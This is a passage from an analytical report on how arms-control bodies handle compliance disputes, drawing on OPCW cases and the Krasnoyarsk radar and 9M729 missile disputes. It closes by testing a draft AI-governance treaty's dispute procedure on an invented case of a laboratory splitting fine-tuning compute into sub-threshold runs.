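As of July 2025, no government had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nobody had used the related procedure for investigating an alleged chemical attack either. The OPCW still trains for both. In May 2025, it trained 13 inspectors with live chemical agents in Slovakia.

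States have had many occasions to use challenge inspections. In April 2018, a week after a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, France and Britain fired missiles at three Syrian sites, 76 of them at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, since they knew the sites' coordinates and could have given them to inspectors. The OPCW had already inspected Barzah twice under a special Council decision and found nothing improper, but by Greengarden's count the Syrian government had 38 days' warning before the first visit.

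He gives several reasons why governments avoid requesting inspections. China, Iran and Russia have maintained that a government must exhaust all consultation first. The European Union replies that Article IX protects the right to an inspection "without prejudice", and that the drafters weakened the duty to consult from "shall" to "should, whenever possible". The EU's reading fits the text better. Governments also worry that the host will refuse the inspection and discredit the procedure, that it will retaliate with a request of its own, or that they will have to reveal intelligence to justify their request.

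Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, puts more weight on the long disuse itself. The longer governments wait, the more attention the first inspection will attract, and the more damage an inconclusive result would do. She also points out that governments have found substitutes. The OPCW similarly says that the drafters had a different political environment in mind, and that members now ask for technical assistance visits and other special missions. It has carried out such work in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

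The substitutes explain fairly well why no government has made a request since 2013, but most of them did not exist in the sixteen years before that. The legal dispute can't have been decisive, because a government could satisfy even the strict reading by consulting first. Fear of an embarrassing or inconclusive result fits the whole period better, though the lack of requests can't prove it. There are also practical obstacles. In May 2025, 51 members had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had given no information on radio frequencies. These gaps look more like a result of governments not expecting to use the procedure than a reason they haven't used it.

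An AI agreement could avoid some of this by requiring a few short-notice visits every year, whether or not anyone suspected a violation. The first serious request for a visit would then seem less exceptional.

### Two requests for clarification

Governments have been more willing to use the earlier steps. In June 2025 Mauritania, Chad and Benin asked the Council to obtain clarification from Sudan, where the civil war and allegations of chemical attacks were continuing. The OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) dates Mauritania's request to 4 June, but the chairperson forwarded all three on 17 June, so the 24-hour limit seems not to have been met. The Council had Sudan's answers by 23 June. In July it noted the requests and the answers and decided to "remain seized" of the matter, meaning to keep it on the agenda.

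It was still there in March 2026. The Director-General told the Council that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for anything more, and that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

The other request concerned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in February 2024. Two years later, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a lethal toxin first found in a South American frog. On 5 March 2026 they asked the Council to obtain clarification from Russia, and the chairperson forwarded the request that day, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). Russia replied eight days later, according to the cover note to the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026). The Council decided to keep this matter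 under consideration as well. France sent another letter on 4 May, which the chairperson passed on in the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

Russia met its deadline, but the procedure had little chance of clarifying anything. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government said that only Russia had the means, motive and opportunity to use the toxin. The five governments had published their conclusion three weeks before they put their questions through the Council, which made it hard for Moscow to answer frankly even if it had wanted to. The SCC's commissioners tried to ask questions before their governments published conclusions. Article IX makes that harder because the Council has to inform every member of any request it handles, so a government that wants privacy has to use the first, bilateral step.

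### A broad definition and three lists

The Navalny case also raised the question of whether the convention covers epibatidine, which is on none of its lists and can come from an animal or a laboratory. The Director-General answered the five governments in about two weeks, on 2 March. He said it did not matter where the chemical came from or how it was made, because any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon.

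He could answer so quickly because the convention defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Under this general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine held for treating water is legal, for example, but it becomes a chemical weapon if someone puts it in a bomb.

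Separately, the convention lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and declarations start at 100 grams a year. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, and declarations start at 30 tonnes. Schedule 2 falls in between.

Bertha points out that although a newly invented poison is illegal as a weapon from the first day, factories don't have to report it and routine inspectors don't look for it until the members add it to a schedule. This is the weakness of the design. The broad definition means members don't have to argue about whether a new weapon is legal, but they still have to argue about the schedules. Three of those arguments, or closely related ones, show how a body with many members settles a borderline case.

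### How dilute is dilute enough?

Factories often handle listed chemicals in mixtures. The convention exempts mixtures with a "low concentration" of a Schedule 2 chemical from declaration, but it left the members to agree on a figure. They began work on one in 1997 and settled on 30 percent in 2000 for most of Schedule 2 and for Schedule 3.

Governments did not agree on concentration limits for the three more dangerous chemicals, in part A of Schedule 2, until December 2009. The most difficult was PFIB, a very poisonous gas that forms as an unwanted by-product when companies make non-stick plastics such as Teflon. A low limit would require those companies to declare a waste stream that they destroy anyway, and to open it to inspectors. But if the limit were high, a government could avoid declaring a large amount of the poison by diluting it. In the meantime governments applied their own limits,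 so the same process could be declarable in one country and exempt in another. Governments that had already written a generous limit into national law had little reason to welcome a strict one.

The compromise used two tests, concentration and quantity. For PFIB it works like this:

| Share of PFIB in the mixture | When a plant has to be declared |
|---|---|
| 1 percent or less | never |
| more than 1 and up to 10 percent | from 1 tonne of PFIB a year |
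| more than 10 percent | above 100 kilograms of PFIB a year |

A plant that produces 15 tonnes of waste a year containing 5 percent PFIB has 0.75 tonnes of the chemical and need not declare it. If the waste doubles to 30 tonnes, the plant has 1.5 tonnes and must declare it. The second test, on total quantity, made the exemption safe because a government that dilutes the gas to stay below 10 percent still has to report it once the total becomes large.

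The members adopted this by consensus, so everyone had the same rule. It took twelve years, but the delay did little harm because PFIB had been around for decades and nobody was rushing to exploit the gap. A limit on distillation would need a similar pair of tests, one for the share of AI-generated text in a training set and one for the total amount, because such text is now all over the web and almost any new training set contains some.

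### Novichok and the price of an objection

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed in secret. The treaty's general definition already made these agents illegal as weapons, but they were not on Schedule 1, so no government had to declare them.

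Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of these chemicals to Schedule 1, and the Council recommended the change in January 2019. Under the convention's simplified procedure for technical changes, the change would have been approved if no member had objected within 90 days, and would have taken effect 180 days after the Director-General notified members of the approval. Russia, which denied any part in the poisoning, objected, so the decision went to the Conference. Russia also had a rival proposal that listed more chemicals. The OPCW's staff advised that some of these did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and Russia eventually dropped them. In November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus, and the additions took effect on 7 June 2020. Bertha notes that this was the first time members had used the procedure to amend the schedules.

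Russia's objection delayed the change by several months and helped Russia add chemicals it had proposed to the list, including a group of carbamate nerve agents that the Western proposal had left out. The result was arguably better than the Western proposal. Members could agree on the rule because neither proposal required them to settle who had poisoned the Skripals, a question of fact they still bitterly disputed.

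### Drugs in the air

In the third dispute, the states could not agree, so they voted. The convention allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Tear gas clearly qualifies, but it was less clear whether police could spray drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as anaesthetics and powerful opioids.

Russian forces had done something of the kind in October 2002, when they pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege. More than 120 hostages died. An anaesthetist adjusts the dose for one patient and monitors their breathing, but nobody can control how much each person in a crowd inhales. Some will inhale several times as much as others, and an amount that puts one person to sleep can kill another. Critics also feared that states would use police work as a cover for developing new weapons.

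Australia and Switzerland pressed the question for years, and the United States joined them. In December 2021 the Conference voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to adopt an understanding that the aerosolised use of such chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Russia, China and Iran were among those voting against, and Russia complained that the majority was in effect amending the convention without following the amendment procedure.

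The complaint has some force. An agreed statement between two parties binds both because both accepted it, but it is doubtful whether a majority can fix a treaty's meaning for the states it outvotes. In 2014 the International Court of Justice declined to treat resolutions of the whaling commission as an agreed interpretation of the whaling treaty, partly because Japan had not supported them. The supporters could reply that they were only interpreting the convention's existing words. The decision probably makes it harder for any government to defend another use of gas like that in the Moscow theatre siege, but the governments most likely to disagree with the rule never accepted it.

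### The destruction deadlines of 2012

The convention gave members that owned chemical weapons ten years to destroy them, until April 2007, and allowed one extension of up to five years. By 2011 the two largest owners were clearly going to miss the final deadline of 29 April 2012. By that date, the United States had destroyed about 90 percent of its stockpile and Russia a little over 60 percent. Libya, which had just been through a civil war, also missed the deadline.

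The rule was clear and nobody disputed the facts, but it was hard to decide how to respond to the delay. The convention did not provide for a second extension, and an amendment would have needed ratification. Iran wanted the members to treat the delay as non-compliance. In December 2011 the Conference instead decided, by 101 votes to 1, that the late countries should finish in the shortest time possible. They had to submit plans with completion dates, report regularly on progress and receive visits. The decision did not find them in violation or formally extend the deadline.

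The arrangement worked, though slowly. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, which completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, as SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* records. A formal finding would not have sped up the work, and the weapons were under inspection the whole time. Iran still had a reasonable complaint about equal treatment, since the members would probably not have been so tolerant of an Iranian stockpile eleven years overdue.

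### Syria: a false declaration and a vote

Syria joined the convention in 2013, under pressure from the West over alleged gas attacks. Bashar al-Assad's government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. By January 2016, all the chemicals it had declared and shipped out had been destroyed. Inspectors later verified the destruction of the 27 production facilities it had declared.

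From 2014, however, OPCW staff kept finding discrepancies in Syria's declaration. They recorded 26 issues, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared. The attacks also continued. Russia and Syria denied that the government was responsible, and the OPCW's fact-finders were mandated to establish only whether an attack had taken place, not who had carried it out. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to create an Investigation and Identification Team that could name the perpetrators.

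The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third. On 9 July, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind the attacks, disclose any remaining chemical weapons, and correct its original declaration of 2013. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* describes the Council's reasoning that if Syria had used sarin in 2017, that declaration could not have covered everything. The decision passed with 29 votes, one more than it needed. Russia, China and Iran voted against it, and nine members abstained.

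Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote in either body, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office. No member had received this penalty before, but it was mild. Syria remained a member with all its obligations, and could still attend meetings and submit papers. For more than three years the suspension had no visible effect on what the Assad government disclosed.

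After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in. By March 2026 the OPCW had visited 20 of the more than 100 locations that might have been involved in the programme. In January 2026 the authorities handed over 34 boxes of documents. The OPCW had also asked them to safeguard 75 undeclared gas cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons, stored at a military base near Aleppo. But when inspectors arrived on 27 January, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, and the next day said they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. The inspectors found parts there that might have come from the cylinders, and Syria opened an investigation.

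The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, by consensus and with 67 sponsors. Syria had not yet completed everything the Council had demanded, as the 2021 decision required. It had amended its declaration in June, but 19 of the 26 issues were still open. The Council could restore the rights anyway because the Conference had already changed the test. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the Council decide by "taking into account any progress made", and stated that this responded to Syria's specific circumstances and set no precedent.

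This was a more honest way to waive a rule than the red paint on the RS-24, because the members said openly that they were making an exception. The underlying obligations stayed in place, and on the same day the Council approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared weapons and verify their storage. Punishing a cooperative government for its predecessor's lies would have made little sense, and keeping its rights suspended might well have weakened its reasons to go on helping. But cooperation does not guarantee a complete account, as the missing cylinders show.

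### What a vote gains and what it costs

Under a consensus rule, Russia alone could have blocked the investigation team, the 90-day demand and the suspension. The Council instead needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for *The Conference of the States Parties*, the Conference must first spend 24 hours looking for consensus, and then needs only two-thirds of those "present and voting", which leaves out abstentions. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that 87 states voted for the suspension and 15 against, with 34 abstaining, so the suspension would have fallen short of two-thirds if abstentions had counted.

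| Decision | For | Against | "For" as share of yes and no votes | "For" as share of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late destruction (Conference, 2011) | 101 | 1 | 99% | 54% |
| Team to name perpetrators (Conference, 2018) | 82 | 24 | 77% | 42% |
| 90-day demand to Syria (Council, 2020) | 29 | 3 | 91% | 71% |
| Suspension of Syria (Conference, 2021) | 87 | 15 | 85% | 45% |
| Aerosolised drugs (Conference, 2021) | 85 | 10 | 89% | 44% |

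All four Conference decisions would have failed under the Council's way of counting. Many governments prefer not to take sides between large powers, and a rule that treats not voting as a "no" gives those powers something close to a veto. The Conference's method avoids that, but it also lets fewer than half the members impose a penalty on behalf of all.

The losers may then stop treating the body as fair. Russia has now failed three times in a row to win a seat on the Council, according to Ukraine's foreign minister in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026-2028*. He is hardly neutral, but the Council's report for March 2026 does list Russia among the observers. Russia, which once had the world's largest declared stockpile of chemical weapons, therefore has no vote in the body that questions it about Navalny. It has stayed in the convention and answered the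 request, so the damage has been bearable so far. It is less clear that the United States or China would stay in an AI agreement if they had no vote in the body that questioned them.

Votes have worked better for finding facts than for settling what a rule means. A majority created the investigation team, which could work without Russia's agreement. In January 2026 the team published its fifth report, which attributed a 2016 chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita to a Syrian air force helicopter. But the team's mandate to name perpetrators covers only Syria. In Ukraine, OPCW experts have confirmed tear gas in samples from the battlefield, where the convention forbids its use, but the members have not authorised anyone to say who used it.

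## When consultation fails: the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile

No council could outvote Washington or Moscow, so when consultation failed, a dispute stayed open until one side gave way or the treaty ended. The Soviet Union gave way over the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1989. The dispute over the 9M729 missile lasted until the INF Treaty ended in 2019.

In both cases, the United States publicly accused Moscow of breaking a central rule and would accept only the destruction of the offending system. Moscow denied the charge and had complaints of its own. Both American presidents were also sceptical of the treaties. Reagan wanted a nationwide missile defence, which the ABM Treaty forbade, and Trump had little faith in arms control. These similarities make the differences easier to see, although two cases are too few to isolate a cause.

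### A radar facing the wrong way

The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the periphery of the country and to face outward. Such a radar can warn of an attack, but it cannot track missiles over the country and guide interceptors to them. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, Nitze and Timbie gave another reason for the rule. Large radars took longer to build than any other part of a missile defence, so a government that wanted to defend its whole territory would have to start illegal construction years ahead, giving the other side time to respond.

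American intelligence detected the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983. It stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. The United States raised it in the SCC that year. Gertz (1985) described the exchange in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, using a secret American report leaked to his newspaper. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, asked the Soviet Union to stop building until the two sides had settled the dispute. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge "groundless". He said the radar would track objects in space, including crewed Soviet spacecraft.

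Ellis replied that a radar in that position could not observe those spacecraft being launched, entering orbit or landing. It also closely resembled radars that the Soviet side had identified as early-warning radars, and it filled an obvious gap in their coverage. The two commissioners disagreed about the radar's purpose, but both knew where it was and which way it faced. A commission can do useful work when both sides know such facts, even if it cannot make either side stop construction.

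Construction continued for four more years. Gorbachev announced a moratorium in October 1987, but the following August the United States would confirm only that work had slowed.

### What Soviet officials knew

In October 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the radar was a violation. He said that Gorbachev's government had needed four years to determine this, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Minister Sees End to Warsaw* (1989). But Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's staff, had already written in a note of 24 December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. He added that the Americans had heard numerous explanations about space and disputed them. The note is held by the National Security Archive, an American group that publishes declassified documents.

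Podvig and Woolf conclude that the Soviet Union apparently put convenience ahead of compliance. A compliant radar would have had to be in north-eastern Siberia, far from major transport routes, and two might have been needed to cover the same gap.

### Whether the violation mattered

Twenty American senators, including Bob Dole and John McCain, wrote to Reagan in 1988 that the radar was probably meant to manage a battle against incoming missiles. They pointed to its power and its position near Soviet missile fields. They also argued that the Soviet Union had given up at least six minutes of warning by building it inland, which made little sense for a radar meant only for warning.

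The technical evidence suggested that the radar was poorly suited to missile defence. It reportedly worked at about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency that modern battle-management radars used. A radar at this frequency is good at spotting distant missiles, but it locates them less precisely, and nuclear explosions in the atmosphere can easily blind it. The Krasnoyarsk radar also had no protection against attack. Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, told Congress that it was "potentially quite vulnerable" and that some analysts therefore doubted its value for missile defence (Gordon, 1986, *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*). Hafemeister calls the radar a clear-cut violation without military significance.

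That is probably right about the radar as a weapon, but the rule was also meant to provide warning time. With the buildings already standing, the Soviet Union would have needed less time to complete a radar network for a nationwide defence. Most of Reagan's advisers considered this loss of warning serious. The loss was real but modest, since one vulnerable radar of the wrong kind would not have brought such a defence much closer.

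### Counter-charges and a visit

The Soviet Union complained that the United States was itself putting new early-warning radars outside its national territory, at Thule and Fylingdales. The United States answered that it was only modernising existing radars there. Podvig and Woolf think the complaint had some technical merit. If a party could replace an old radar with a far more capable one and call it modernisation, the limit on future radars would constrain that party much less at those sites.

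The Russian arms control researcher Stefanovich argues in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, a commentary on Podvig and Woolf's paper, that they should have examined this complaint more closely. He considers it important that the American radars never became as prominent an issue as Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet Union eventually demolished its radar, while the United States kept both of its own. The relative strength of the legal arguments does not fully explain this difference.

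In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of Congress and their experts visit the site, which the ABM Treaty did not require. The visitors largely agreed that the radar was unsuited to managing a missile defence, but they confirmed that its location and direction broke the rule. They also doubted that it would be much use for tracking objects in space. Soviet representatives had to concede this last point in the SCC and so lost their main defence.

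Moscow then tried to get something in return for the radar. A Soviet leadership memo of November 1987, signed by Shevardnadze and five others, proposed that both sides mothball their disputed radars and drop the complaints (*Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, National Security Archive). As a last resort, the Soviet Union could dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if neither country used its right to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

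### From a breach to a demolition list

The Reagan administration considered declaring the radar a material breach, a violation of a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. This would have let the United States suspend some or all of the ABM Treaty. *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, a staff paper that Powell, the national security adviser, sent Reagan in July 1988, sets out the debate. Supporters of a declaration thought that if the administration would not act on so clear a case, later administrations would never act on doubtful ones. Opponents pointed out that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak.

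Instead, the administration made a threat at the treaty's five-year review in August 1988, saying that it would have to consider declaring a material breach. It also said that it could conclude no START agreement while the radar stood, and that even a complete freeze on construction would not be enough (U.S. government, *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review*, 1988). The meeting ended without a settlement.

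Only weeks later, Shultz and Shevardnadze were discussing how much of the radar had to go. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet side offered to destroy the face of the transmitter antenna and keep the building for a space research centre. The Americans wanted to destroy both antennas and the buildings that housed them. Nitze and Timbie told the Soviet side exactly what would end the dispute. The site had to lose its early-warning capability, and rebuilding it had to take as long as the treaty's drafters had expected in 1972. The power supply and support buildings could stay.

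In a September 1989 letter to President George H. W. Bush, Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar. The next month, Shevardnadze told parliament that the station, "the size of an Egyptian pyramid", had stood in the way of further agreements.

Podvig and Woolf explain the concession mainly by the Soviet leadership's interest in disarmament and START. Stefanovich emphasises the leadership's fear that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty and be free to build Reagan's missile defence. The 1987 memo supports his explanation, since the condition it set for giving up the radar was a promise of ten years without withdrawal from the treaty. The two motives are compatible. Moscow eventually gave up the radar without that promise, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

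The SCC did not produce this settlement. In *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (1988), Graybeal and Krepon listed Krasnoyarsk among the problems the commission had failed to resolve satisfactorily, and wrote that such problems had contributed to Reagan's decision in May 1986 to stop observing the SALT limits. The commission had, however, given the two sides a place to test the Soviet explanation, which had lost most of its credibility by 1988.

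### The Special Verification Commission, busy and then idle

The INF Treaty's commission was busy at first because the two countries were destroying nearly 2,700 missiles under inspection. Many of the problems were small. In March 1990, Soviet officials refused for ten days to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving the Votkinsk factory, then relented after the Americans changed their procedures. Another time, some SS-20 missiles and launchers stood briefly just outside two sites where the Soviet Union was supposed to destroy them, and the sites' boundaries were moved. Hafemeister attributes most of these cases to Soviet sloppiness and disagreements over procedure.

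A more serious case came up in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23 missiles. The Soviet Union was supposed to have destroyed all its SS-23s by the previous November, and the United States had not known that East Germany had any. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had 72 of the missiles, which Moscow said it had transferred before the treaty took effect. The United States accused the Soviet Union of negotiating in bad faith and found a probable violation. But according to Hafemeister, American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles that the United States controlled jointly with West Germany.

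The Bush administration kept pressing for the destruction of the SS-23s but told the Senate that it would not delay START over them. The United States had refused to conclude START while the Krasnoyarsk radar stood. Military danger alone does not explain the difference, since the SS-23s were working missiles and the radar was an unfinished building. By then other governments held the missiles, which made it harder to blame Moscow or demand a remedy.

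Inspections ended in 2001, and Stefanovich notes that the commission did not meet between 2003 and 2016. It met only on request, so it could stop meeting without anyone deciding to close it.

Russia had unresolved complaints throughout the gap. In 1999 it had objected to missiles that the United States used as targets in missile defence tests, because they flew like the weapons the treaty banned. Soon afterwards it also complained in the commission about armed drones. Stefanovich says that Russia did not insist on eliminating either system and wanted to adapt the treaty to newer technology. In Russia's view, the meetings stopped because the United States would not address these complaints. His account relies heavily on Russian government statements, but Podvig and Woolf also date the complaints to well before the dispute over the 9M729, so Russia cannot have invented them in response to it.

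### Two series of tests

The American case against the 9M729 depended on combining two kinds of test. Coats said in November 2018 that Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. He said Russia then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*).

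Each flight could look legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a missile that could reach a forbidden range and a vehicle that could carry and fire it. Coats thought Russia had deliberately disguised the programme and had probably expected the permitted missiles it was testing at the same site to conceal it.

The treaty banned moving such a missile to a mobile launcher. To apply that ban, the United States had to prove that the same missile had flown in both series of tests, and no single photograph could prove this. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggested that this was partly why the Obama administration had not released "smoking gun" evidence. A rule that adds up several training runs on one AI model would need similar proof that the model was the same each time.

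The United States was slow to take the matter to the commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* cites press reports that American officials had noticed suspicious activity by 2008 and began telling members of Congress in late 2011. A former official writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) dates American awareness of the missile to after 2010. The main steps were:

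| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The United States raises its concerns with Russia through diplomats |
| July 2014 | It makes the charge public without naming the missile |
| November 2016 | The Special Verification Commission discusses the charge for the first time |
| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile |
| Late 2017 | The United States names the 9M729, and the commission meets again |
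| November 2018 | Coats explains the two series of tests |
| February 2019 | Both governments suspend the treaty |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |

### Denials, a display and a refusal

Russia said it had never tested a ground-launched missile to a forbidden range, and that the United States had provided no evidence. The American government replied that it had told Russia which companies built the missile and its launcher, what the Russians called the launcher's chassis, and where the tests took place. Podvig and Woolf are virtually certain that Russia knew which missile the Americans meant.

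For more than four years, Russia denied that the missile existed, according to the State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). After the United States published the missile's name, Russia acknowledged the 9M729 but said that it was an upgraded short-range missile. A deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017. That figure did not address the charge about the earlier flights from a fixed launcher, and Coats said that Russia refused to discuss those flights.

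This damages Russia's credibility, but the United States also made the dispute harder to settle. It had shown its evidence to some NATO allies but not to Russia. Podvig and Woolf criticise the United States for releasing information piecemeal and for keeping the matter out of the commission for so long. The Obama administration also apparently made detailed talks conditional on an admission of guilt, so Russia could say that it did not know what the United States would accept as a return to compliance. The United States had a reason to be cautious, according to Coats, who believed that Russia kept demanding information to learn how the Americans had detected the violation.

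In January 2019, two weeks before an American deadline, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not fly beyond 500 kilometres. In return, the United States would demonstrate that its Mk-41 launchers at a missile defence site in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The American navy fired Tomahawk cruise missiles from the same kind of launcher at sea, and Russia had complained about the land-based version since at least July 2014.

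The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and their supporting equipment. Russia then showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and the press. It said that the 9M729 was slightly longer than a permitted missile, the 9M728, because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials did not attend. They dismissed the event as public relations and pointed out that displaying a canister does not show how far the missile can fly.

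The technical objection was sound, because even a convincing demonstration would not have shown what Russia had flown from the fixed launcher years before. But inspectors might have learned something by measuring the missile's fuel space, and the START commission had spent years developing similar measurements. Accepting the offer would probably not have saved the treaty, but it might have given the two governments their first shared facts about the missile.

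Soon after the treaty ended, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile from an Mk-41-type launcher. Stefanovich thinks this appears to have vindicated the Russian complaint. The test showed that such a launcher could work on land, but not that the launchers in Romania could have fired cruise missiles without modification, a question that a visit might have settled.

The military importance of the 9M729 was uncertain too. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", though he thought it increased the risk to American allies. By late 2018 Russia had several battalions of the missiles, and Coats described them as a direct threat to most of Europe.

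### Politics and procedure

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| Facts both sides accepted | The radar's location and direction | Before late 2017, almost none; then that the missile existed |
| Evidence the accuser could show | The building itself | Withheld from Russia and the public |
| First discussion in the commission | Within months of detection | About three years after the first complaint |
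| Right to inspect | None, but Moscow allowed a visit | None after 2001; Moscow offered a display |
| Larger bargain | START, and limits on missile defence | Nothing comparable |
| Will to keep the treaty | Strong in Moscow, divided in Washington | Doubtful in both capitals |

Podvig and Woolf conclude that how governments handle compliance disputes is largely a political choice, and that their commitment to arms control matters most. Katayev's note fits this conclusion, since it shows that an official in Moscow understood the violation almost three years before the government gave up the radar. A lack of information is therefore very unlikely to explain the delay. In the missile case, too, Russia surely knew what it had built. The United States chose not to hold up START over the SS-23s and not to press Russia over the RS-24, which also suggests that the accuser chooses how much a violation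 will matter.

Inspection rights explain less than they might seem to. Neither treaty gave the United States a right to visit the disputed system when it alleged a violation. A Foreign Service Journal article argues, plausibly, that the end of inspections left the INF Treaty vulnerable. But those inspections covered sites connected with the old missiles, and Podvig and Woolf point out that the treaty's procedures were not designed to verify the characteristics of new ones. Even if the inspections had continued, they might easily have missed the 9M729.

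Some of the contrast also came from the objects themselves. The radar was a huge building whose orientation could not be changed before visitors arrived, while the case against the missile rested on its test history. American officials in the 1980s would have had just as much trouble proving that history without exposing their sources.

Procedure still mattered. At Krasnoyarsk, the American list of structures to demolish shifted the argument from whether the Soviet Union had violated the treaty to how much of the radar it had to tear down. In the 9M729 dispute, Russia had no such list during the Obama years, and the one it finally received covered the entire missile system. A list works only if the accused state has a reason to accept it, but it can then make agreement easier.

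Timing also mattered. The Special Verification Commission first discussed the 9M729 about a month before Russia apparently deployed it. If the commission had been meeting regularly in 2009 and 2010, while the two governments were negotiating New START, the Americans could have asked about the tests when relations were better and Russia had only a development programme to give up. But they may not yet have been sure enough of their evidence, and asking early had not stopped the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Soviet Union refused an interim halt and kept building.

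Podvig and Woolf write that a working commission and clear treaty terms can widen the choices open to political leaders. Stefanovich accepts their central conclusion, and his main addition concerns the accuser's conduct. The commission did not hear Russia's complaints about drones and target missiles for thirteen years, and Russia then had little reason to expect fair treatment of its own case there. Hearing those complaints might not have changed Russian policy, but it would have required little of the United States and kept the commission in use.

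## Trying the procedure on AI cases: fine-tuning, distillation and scaffolding

The disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile each lasted about six years. Under the MIRI draft, an accused government would have five days to explain itself. No government has used the draft's procedure, but the text is detailed enough to test on invented cases. The three below cover fine-tuning, distillation and scaffolding.

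### From notice to finding

Article XI of the draft sets out how a dispute would proceed.

1. A government notifies another of its concern, which can be about an ambiguous situation or possible non-compliance, and sends the same notice to the Director-General and the Executive Council.
2. The other government acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides clarification within five days.
3. If this does not resolve the matter, the complaining government can ask the Council to help adjudicate and clarify it, and can request a challenge inspection.
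4. The Council supplies any relevant information it has. It can also ask the technical staff to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
5. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the government give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective action.

Scher and colleagues cut the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day limit for answers to five days, and think even that may be too long. They hope the process is fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they use force. But the deadlines bind only the accused government, so the Council can take as long as it likes, and Article XI does not address whether the disputed activity may continue in the meantime. It is also unclear whether the five days run from the notice or from the acknowledgement, a difference of up to a day and a half.

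Article XI also does not mention agreed statements. If a case exposed a gap in the rules, the parties would have to close it through other articles, which let the technical staff change definitions unless the United States or China vetoes the change. The closed technical sessions would be the natural place to work out the new wording.

### Twelve small runs on one old model

In the first invented case, a laboratory downloads an open model that another company trained before the agreement took effect. The laboratory fine-tunes it twelve times in succession, each time starting from the result of the previous run, and uses $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP per run. No single run reaches the monitoring limit of $10^{22}$, so the laboratory reports nothing. Together, however, the runs come to

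$$12 \times (9 \times 10^{21}) = 1.08 \times 10^{23}$$

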